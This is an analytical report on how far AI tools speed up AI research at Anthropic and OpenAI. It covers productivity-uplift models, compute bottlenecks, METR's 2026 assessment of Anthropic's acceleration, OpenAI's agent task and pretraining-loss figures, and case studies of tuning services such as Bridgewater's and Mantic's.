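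The estimate depends much more on β. The same formula would give an uplift of 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding before AI, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β but keeps it at 0.5 throughout.

Kwa also considers several reasons why the new code may be less valuable than the old. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and adjusting for this lowers the uplift to 2.3–2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In a small sample from METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines, with a wide margin of error. Correcting for both effects gives an uplift of 1.8–2.1.

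The formula also assumes that researchers spend their time on whatever helps research most. But coding with agents can be fun, and Kwa reports that people at METR generate a lot of barely useful code they would never have written by hand. Some of Anthropic's new code presumably also goes into products. If the new code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has little value, useful code has risen by a factor of only 2.7, and Cobb-Douglas gives an uplift of 1.6.

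AI may also speed up work other than coding. If it does so by a factor of 1.3, the basic estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa's overall guess is about 2.5. The argument makes it hard to believe that researcher uplift at Anthropic was close to 1 by mid-2026, but it could have been below 2.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher median estimate, a fourfold productivity gain, in a March 2026 survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers the literal reading, in which Anthropic would gain as much from its AI tools as from having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. That gain would be well above both Kwa's overall guess and the median gains in value from METR's survey.

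### Adding compute

The same kind of formula can combine researchers' work with the chips they share:

P = L^a × K^(1−a)

P is the pace of improvement, L is research labour including any uplift from AI, and K is the compute available for research. Kwa guesses that an uplift of about 3.5 would double the pace if compute stayed fixed. This implies 3.5^a = 2, so the exponent a is ln 2 / ln 3.5, or about 0.55. The exponent comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and is a rough estimate.

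With the same exponent, METR's survey figures of 1.4 to 2 would give a research speed-up of 1.2 to 1.5, and Kwa's figure of 2.5 would give about 1.7. This may explain why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling, even if its researchers were getting more than twice as much done.

In practice, compute grows too. Kwa puts the growth at threefold a year, which multiplies P by 3^0.45, or about 1.6. A one-time uplift of 2.5 therefore raises P by about as much as one year's growth in compute.

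In the formula, code optimisers count as an increase in K. A tool that made every experiment 1.5 times as fast would act like 50% more compute and raise the pace by a factor of 1.2, even with no uplift. Coding agents, by contrast, use compute that could have gone to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

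### Does scarce compute cap the gain?

If σ for labour and compute is below 1, there is a limit to how fast extra labour can make progress, because eventually every chip is busy with the best available experiment. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this limit using a more general formula:

P = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

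This gives labour and compute equal weight. With K fixed at 1, it gives the following research speed-ups:

| Elasticity σ | 3.5 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 10 | no limit |

The value of σ hardly matters for an uplift of 3.5. For 100 times the labour, which a laboratory might have if AI could do all of its research, the answer ranges from 2 to 10 depending on σ. The dispute over compute bottlenecks is therefore much more about the effect of future automation than about what tuning tools do now.

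Sceptics at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate that σ is about 0.7 for US manufacturing, which would cap progress at around six times its present pace. Forethought objects that such estimates come from cases where the ratio of workers to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and that they cover only extra workers, not smarter or faster ones. Researchers with abundant labour could also run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the bad ones early. Estimates of σ over longer periods tend to be closer to 1 because companies reorganise their work.

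The sceptics could reply that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, and that small experiments aren't enough. Forethought answers that this number has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good argument against a strict bottleneck. But total compute grew quickly over that decade, so the period is a poor guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing.

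Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at AI laboratories directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on companies buying more of an input when it gets cheaper. If a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages leads laboratories to use about 2.6% more compute per employee, σ is about 2.6.

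That was roughly their result, 2.58, when they counted compute alone. When they instead counted near-frontier experiments, by comparing research compute with the compute used to train each laboratory's models, they got −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first version of the model implies that labour can easily replace compute, and the second implies that labour can't replace compute at all.

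The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one-third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which makes the one-third figure look doubtful.

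Under the second version, code optimisation would help less. A tool that halved the compute needed for all training would let the laboratory run near-frontier experiments with less compute, but it would also let the laboratory train a larger frontier model with the same chips. The laboratory could then run no more experiments near the new frontier than it could previously run near the old one.

Greenblatt and Lifland offer a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. If a laboratory with the same compute but fewer researchers and less time would make much less progress, then a laboratory with many fast automated researchers should make much more. The comparison is useful, but the two effects may differ in size. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 0.71, a tenfold cut in labour slows progress by a factor of 4.1, while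 a tenfold increase speeds it up by a factor of only 2.4.

Historical data don't clearly separate the effects of labour and hardware either. *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* estimates that algorithms have been improving three- to fourfold a year, while labour has grown about 1.6-fold a year and hardware fourfold. If hardware caused nearly all of the improvement, extra labour would add little. Forethought thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI could improve its own software enough in one year to match a 100,000-fold increase in training compute, with no new hardware.

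### When would progress accelerate by itself?

A larger question is whether each improvement could make the next one come sooner, with no growth in human labour or compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it happens if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on capability) > 1

The return to research describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year in recent years. At that value, once algorithms are twice as efficient, a laboratory needs twice the research effort to keep improving them at the same rate.

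Better AI would have to supply that extra effort. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. For research effort to double over those 4.5 points, each point would have to increase it by about 15%. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to increase Anthropic's research effort by about 15%.

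The actual gain has probably been smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they reported, the average gain is 9% per point. With Kwa's estimate of 2.5, it is about 6%, which raises total research effort by only about 3% if labour has an exponent of 0.55. But these are averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising.

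The 15% threshold is uncertain too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of the return to research for three areas of AI, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. A return of 1.2 would lower the threshold to about 13% per point, and a return of 1.9 to 8%, just below the highest estimate of the actual gain. But the margins of error are very wide, with one estimate running from 0.4 to 2.7. Compute also grew fast during the period, so some of the apparent return to research may be due to more chips.

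Using average returns from the three areas, the paper calculates that if AI could do all AI research, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. Progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, provided that limited compute, limited data and long training runs didn't slow it down. Eth and Davidson (2025) had earlier argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that such feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Today's tools are well short of full automation, and Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that productivity gains haven't yet reached the threshold, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

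### Where tuning tools fit in

If we treat Google's 1% saving on Gemini's training time as a 1% improvement in algorithms, it would add about 0.065 points to the index. At 9% per point, that would increase research effort by about 0.6%, less than the 1% needed to keep up the pace. The saving is still worth having, but on these figures it wouldn't lead to ever-faster improvements.

Tuning tools also improve some parts of AI development much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts" that later fade. Suppose training has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total cost falls by 45%, but the improved part is now only 9% of what remains, so improving it further saves little. Some parts can also improve only up to a limit. For example, if a kernel already runs a chip at half its maximum speed, an optimiser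 can at most double the kernel's speed on that chip.

The effect also depends on the kind of improvement a tool makes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between getting more AI research work from each chip and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. Code optimisers mainly do the first. In the paper's model, research requires many different tasks that can't easily replace one another, so extra AI labour is of limited use while people still have to do some of them. A tuning agent could help more if it taught models to do research tasks that currently need a person.

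There is little evidence so far that time saved on tuning leads to faster capability growth, because the published tests of tuning agents didn't check whether the tuned models became better at research.

Tuning's advantage over other kinds of AI research is speed. A frontier training run can take three months or more, while developers can improve a finished model repeatedly through post-training. If agents could raise a model's research ability this way, the improvement cycle could be much shorter.

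Progress can also speed up without a self-sustaining loop. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much faster AI software would improve in that case, assuming compute keeps growing at a steady rate. But the tools would have to keep getting better to sustain the faster pace. Suppose researcher uplift rises from 1 to 2.5 and stays there. With a labour exponent of 0.55, algorithms would at first improve 1.7 times as fast. But if a doubling of efficiency also makes further improvements twice as hard to find, the pace would gradually return to its old level, leaving algorithms 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. If efficiency normally triples each year, that is a lead of between five and six months.

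## How much faster are the leading laboratories improving their models?

Anthropic has improved its models about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, measured on its own benchmark index, and AI probably caused most of the increase. OpenAI has published a lot about how its researchers use AI agents, but the signs of acceleration are mixed. Both companies' figures cover every kind of AI help, from writing code to answering technical questions, and neither has separated out automated tuning.

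### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it could see, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, the efficiency of training methods over time, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

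The main result comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne's notes on an Anthropic system card, describes an index of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting separate straight lines to the scores over time for an earlier and a later period, then dividing the later slope by the earlier one.

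METR estimates that Anthropic has improved its models 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This wider range makes sense because the confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong things.

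METR's figure depends heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Anthropic had published a ratio of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi points out that, with the public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived and no lasting change in the rate.

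#### Could extra compute explain it?

Models trained with more compute are usually better, so faster growth in compute was the obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration. Compute was already growing before October 2025, and the earlier slope includes the effect of that growth, so only faster growth would make the line steeper. METR had Anthropic's training compute figures and is confident that faster compute growth didn't cause the acceleration. Outsiders can't repeat METR's comparison without those figures.

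Training compute would have had to grow much faster than usual to explain the steeper slope by itself. By Ho and colleagues' estimates for the industry, better algorithms supply about 0.3 of the 0.55 units that models gain each year, and compute supplies the other 0.25. If algorithms had kept improving at the old rate, compute would have had to supply about 0.75 units, three times its usual contribution, to make the slope 1.9 times as steep. If training compute normally grows fourfold a year, it would have had to grow about 60-fold, which METR could hardly have missed. Extra compute for experiments, however, could have contributed by helping researchers find better algorithms.

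#### How much did AI contribute?

Infobae reports METR's estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR stresses that the number is very uncertain, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the faster trend began.

The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.18, so AI makes Anthropic's current progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9/1.18). This is close to the research speed-up of 1.7 implied by Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift, though both numbers are rough enough that the agreement could be luck.

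### Why METR discounted the twelvefold reports

In polls on Slack, Anthropic's internal chat system, staff using the company's most capable unreleased model reported an average twelvefold productivity gain. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, the average was sixfold.

Taken literally, a twelvefold uplift means doing what used to be eight hours of work in 40 minutes, including the meetings, reading and thinking. It also fits badly with the index. With the labour exponent of 0.55 from the previous section, it would speed up research almost fourfold, which is above the top of METR's range for Anthropic's progress. METR also notes that a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

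METR (2026) had already objected to an Anthropic staff survey in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. The March survey that gave the fourfold median was larger, with 130 employees. But Anthropic itself thinks the true figure is a bit lower, according to The Decoder, and Redwood Research's post on the survey describes a literal fourfold speed-up of all work as very unlikely.

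The rise from 4 to 6 to 12 might still reflect a real trend if people exaggerated by the same amount each time. But the March survey and the Slack polls asked different groups in different ways, and enthusiasm about a new model could easily have caused some of the rise.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, describe its access, and say which findings depended on the removed material.

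Readers can therefore see the ratio of 1.9 but not what drives it. They also can't check METR's finding that it saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

The hidden evidence may not be conclusive either. METR says that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR's team also disagreed somewhat among themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

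Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day of publication. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

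That is a good reason to withhold a training method, but a weaker one to withhold totals, such as how much of the speed-up came from post-training, which would reveal much less to a competitor. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a financial interest in how investors saw its progress.

### Two objections to the 1.9

#### An unusually slow baseline

The ratio of later to earlier growth could be high because the earlier growth was slow rather than because the later growth was fast. METR lists this as a limitation, noting that there are reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

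Reasoning models show how this could happen. Epoch AI finds that the best models on its public index have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Suppose a company gained 6 points a year for the first 11 months of METR's baseline period and 14 a year for the remaining 8, for an average of 9.4. If it then continued at 14, it would appear to have accelerated by a factor of 1.5, even with no help from AI in its research. This calculation leaves out the one-off jump that reasoning models also brought, which would raise the baseline and shrink the effect.

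The public index also shows much less recent acceleration than Anthropic's. Epoch AI describes the index's rise of 14 points a year as a straight line. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. That is only 1.17 times Epoch AI's figure, although the two versions may not be directly comparable.

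This difference may be partly because Anthropic's index includes unreleased models and mostly private benchmarks. A company that started behind its rivals can also improve faster than the frontier for a while by catching up. The price of compute could be a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd noted in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that prices might be rising, as one would expect if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. Growing demand for AI also raises prices, so this is weak evidence by itself.

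#### Tasks that are easy to grade

Anthropic's index shares the public index's bias towards easily checked tasks, so its models may be improving more slowly at everything else.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is already visible in data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Forecasters often track the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. Naam says this length grew much more slowly for real work at OpenAI between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. Naam hardly uses Anthropic's data, because the company hasn't released comparable detail. The argument therefore gives reason to doubt benchmarks in general, but it doesn't show that the 1.9 is wrong.

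Estimates of the speedup could also be too low. METR says that Anthropic's index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, and that some growth rates have risen further recently.

### Anthropic's own estimates and its threshold

Anthropic's published estimates rose over the year:

| Source | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | "Well short of" a doubling |
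| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | Significant, but less than a doubling |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, autumn 2026 | About 1.7 times |
| METR, November 2026 | 1.9 times |

In its June post *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said the eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. In its August risk report, Anthropic became less confident that the speed-up was still less than twofold, because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements, according to Benzinga (2026). METR later reviewed both the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration overall, KSL reported.

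The August report compared the pace of Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI, while METR's 1.9 compares the pace of improvement with an earlier period and includes every cause. If METR's 80% is right, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.6, so both statements could be true.

The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wasn't presented as speaking for the study's team, read the team's report and the policy and thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. The evidence puts Anthropic very near or over the threshold if the test is whether progress has doubled compared with the past, but the central estimate is still below it if the test is whether AI alone has doubled the pace. McCandlish promised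 that Anthropic would report on where it stands against the policy.

### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 18 November it published a second, more detailed account, *Research acceleration*.

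Between March and October, agents' estimated success without human help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain all of the rise. The results also varied widely by type of work:

| Type of task | Completed without human help |
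|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Doubling an agent's success rate doesn't double a researcher's speed. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the attempt fails, the researcher does the task alone. At 23% success, the average time is 159 minutes, a speed-up of 1.13 times. At 46%, it is 117 minutes, a speed-up of 1.54 times. Agents whose failures are hard to spot would save less time, because checking takes longer.

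#### Use has grown faster than success

At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September and just over $600 in mid-August. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. In October, each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days every day, 11 times as much as in May.

These figures measure effort, not results. An agent that spends six hours on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours on a good idea. OpenAI has some evidence that more work is getting done: the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that researchers also had more compute by then.

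#### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff how much of their team's headcount and, separately, how much of its compute they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of headcount and 30% of compute. These questions are better than "how much faster are you?" because they make people compare the agents with something else they value.

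The answers suggest a modest speed-up. If a team with agents does as well at 60% of its size as the full team does without them, the agents multiply the team's labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. With a labour exponent of 0.55, research goes about 1.3 times as fast. The answer about compute implies a smaller speed-up. If a team with agents and 70% of its chips does as well as one with all of its chips and no agents, the agents speed up research by a factor of 1/0.7^0.45, or about 1.17. But the questions were hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to say they would give up 40% of their colleagues.

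In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). This comparison is better evidence about engineering help than about research as a whole.

#### Who had the ideas?

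OpenAI's pretraining researchers said that people came up with all of the core ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and that models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said their idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

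These accounts are from memory, and the people who gave them may prefer to see themselves as the source of the ideas. Still, the accounts suggest that agents are beginning to contribute to research design, and that this change came first in pretraining.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November OpenAI published a different measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It shows how well each of the company's pretrained models predicts text that it hasn't seen, in this case code from OpenAI's own codebase. The measure is the average loss per token:

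loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p_i)

N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave the correct i-th token before seeing it. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. Pachocki calls the loss log-perplexity.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that produced major results in mathematics about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as the formula does, GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of 40%, and the mathematics model 47%.

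METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute, would have suggested a slowdown. The faster decline gives some support to the view that progress has accelerated.

#### Why this isn't a sevenfold gain in ability

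The sevenfold figure compares two rates of decline in loss, and the earlier rate was very low. If loss had been falling by 0.02 a year and then fell by 0.14 a year, that would also be a sevenfold acceleration. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models became far more capable in those years, mainly through post-training and reasoning, which the measure leaves out. A sevenfold faster decline in loss therefore can't mean that ability is growing seven times as fast.

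Part of the flat stretch may come from a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens. It is unclear whether the record corrects for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the new tokens each covered 5% more code on average, a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change would hide progress in the earlier period and make the later acceleration look larger. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Zvi doubts it, but OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of test data is small.

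The lowest possible loss is also unknown. Some of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 removes 20% of the avoidable error if that minimum is 0.6, but only 8% if it is 0.3. Pachocki expects that as models approach the minimum, smaller falls in loss will bring larger gains in ability, so the sevenfold figure could also understate some changes.

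#### What caused the fall?

Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. OpenAI has, however, seen AI contribute meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Pachocki thinks it is conceivable that AI will drive a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

OpenAI's estimate differs from METR's finding that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. The two companies may really differ, but the estimates also cover different things. OpenAI's covers only pretraining and counts growth in compute as a cause, whereas METR looked at overall capability after ruling out faster growth in training compute, so it would be a mistake to apply the 80% to OpenAI's curve.

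### How much can we credit to automated tuning?

No one has published an estimate of the speedup, and the public data probably aren't enough to make one. METR saw records of how Anthropic's reinforcement learning, use of chips and use of data had improved. Code optimisers and tuning agents would affect all three, so the records might have allowed a rough estimate, but outsiders don't have them.

Anthropic's recurring test of how well each new model can speed up training code comes closest to measuring this kind of tool directly. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Models have become much better at optimising code, but the test doesn't measure how much faster Anthropic trains its own models. Their code probably has much less room for improvement, like the Gemini code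 on which AlphaEvolve saved 1%.

Tuning agents that work alone are unlikely to be a main cause of any speedup. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. As METR understands it, AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though there are early signs that this could change soon.

OpenAI's task figures suggest why. A tuning job might require an agent to build a training environment, launch the run and monitor it. If each step succeeded independently at the rate OpenAI reports, the agent would complete all three without help only 8% of the time (0.29 × 0.35 × 0.79). OpenAI measured these rates on separate tasks of varying difficulty, so the 8% is only an illustration. It is consistent with the contrast with PostTrainBench, where strong agents almost always get a small model to train on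 a single GPU. Launching a run at a large laboratory may involve shared clusters, unfamiliar internal software and far more expensive mistakes.

Automated tuning could still matter as part of a researcher's work. An agent that watches a run overnight and reports a fault saves computing power as well as time, even if a person launched the run and chose its settings. On METR's central estimates, all the AI help at Anthropic together adds about 72% to the old pace. Automated tuning probably accounts for well under half of that increase, which also comes from help with ordinary coding, data analysis, debugging and literature searches.

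## Do tuning services push the frontier forward or spread existing ability?

Tuning services mostly spread ability that the leading laboratories already have. The exceptions are narrow tasks, where some customers have used private data or specialised tools to match or beat the best general models.

A service pushes the frontier forward if someone uses it to build a model that does a task better than any existing model. It spreads ability if it lets more people reach a level that others have already reached, or lets them reach it more cheaply. The leading laboratories have little to gain directly because, according to Thinking Machines Lab, they already use an interface like Tinker's internally. Outside services can therefore affect their models only through new methods, more researchers or competition.

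### Bridgewater's model of financial judgement

Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, wanted a model that could pick out the documents its investors would find worth reading. Five researchers at its AIA Labs describe the result in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, a June 2026 Thinking Machines post. They chose six tasks from investors' daily work, such as deciding whether a news article matters to an investment professional and finding where the boilerplate in an email begins. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the judgment of Bridgewater's investors.

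The first training labels came from non-experts and were often wrong. The researchers trained a model on them, ran it on the same documents, and sent investors only the cases where the model and the label disagreed. They then used Tinker to train Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, with reinforcement learning, and tested it on held-out documents.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen3-235B | 44.8% |
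| Frontier models, simple prompt | about 50% |
| Qwen3-235B with standard GRPO | 73.5% |
| Best frontier model, expert prompt | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B with the final recipe | 84.7% |

The tuned model made 30% fewer mistakes than the best frontier model and cost about a fourteenth as much to run per task. The total saving depends on how many documents Bridgewater processes and on the costs of training and the investors' time, which the post doesn't give.

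GPT-5.5 was the best frontier model in the test, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI*. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has released Opus 5.5. One of these may have closed the gap, but general progress seemed to help little on these tasks. GPT-5.4 was only marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2 and cost 43% more.

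Bridgewater chose the tasks, supplied the labels and ran the test. It doesn't say how often two of its investors agree with each other, which would show how much room for improvement there is above 84.7%. The frontier models could learn what these investors find interesting only from a prompt, a disadvantage that has little to do with general ability. Bridgewater credits "proprietary investor-taste labels" for the result. The tuned model therefore pushes the frontier forward on matching Bridgewater's own judgements, but the test doesn't show that it is better at finance in general than GPT-5.5. The gain is unlikely to spread through the service, because Thinking Machines Lab promises never to train on customers' content.

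Some of the same people later worked on a task with public answers. *Putting Task Expertise into RL to Achieves State-of-the-Art on Text-to-SQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes work by researchers from Bridgewater and the University of Illinois, with Thinking Machines Lab, on turning plain-language questions into database queries. The best AI score on BIRD, a public benchmark for this task, had risen from just under 70% in 2024 to 82%, while people score about 93%. A record on a public benchmark is better evidence than a result on a private test because other teams can try to beat it.

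### Mantic's forecasting model

Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, used Tinker to train OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" The more probability the model gave to what happened, the higher the reward. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, reports the results on questions from a forecasting tournament for AI systems that the website Metaculus ran in the second quarter of 2025.

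Metaculus scores a yes-or-no forecast like this:

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% always scores 0, and a forecast of 100% for the actual outcome scores 100. Tuning raised gpt-oss-120b's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general models. Before tuning, gpt-oss-120b typically assigned a probability of about 65% to the actual outcome, compared with about 69% after.

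Much of the gain from tuning depended on Mantic's other software. Research agents collect information for the model, which then uses special tools to state its probabilities. Without this software, tuning added about 3 points instead of 7.2. Mantic's system had already beaten most professional forecasters in a Metaculus competition in autumn 2025 without any tuning.

Mantic ran the comparison itself, on past questions, and doesn't report the training cost. Its training questions covered August 2024 to December 2025, which includes the test quarter. Even if none of the test questions were among them, the model could have learned something about how events in that quarter turned out, which could easily explain such a small lead.

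Combining models gives better evidence that tuning added something new. The best mixture of five forecasts took two from the tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. This mixture beat each model alone, and removing the tuned model hurt it more than removing any other except Grok 4. The tuned model makes different mistakes from the others, so it can improve a group forecast even if it is no better alone. However, Mantic seems to have chosen and scored the mixture on the same questions, which would exaggerate the benefit.

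Other results are less favourable to tuning. *Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for AI forecasting* describes tuning o4-mini through OpenAI's service and entering it in a small Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025. The tuned model did better than the untuned baseline on numerical questions but worse on yes-or-no questions and worse overall, though the sample was small.

Newer general models can also catch up quickly. Gemini 3.1 has since replaced Gemini 3 Pro, and by May 2026 it was approaching the accuracy of Metaculus users' combined forecast, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The same article cites a Metaculus estimate that specialised forecasting software is worth about nine months of progress in general models. If tuning gives a similar lead, a customer would have to tune a new model every year or so to stay ahead.

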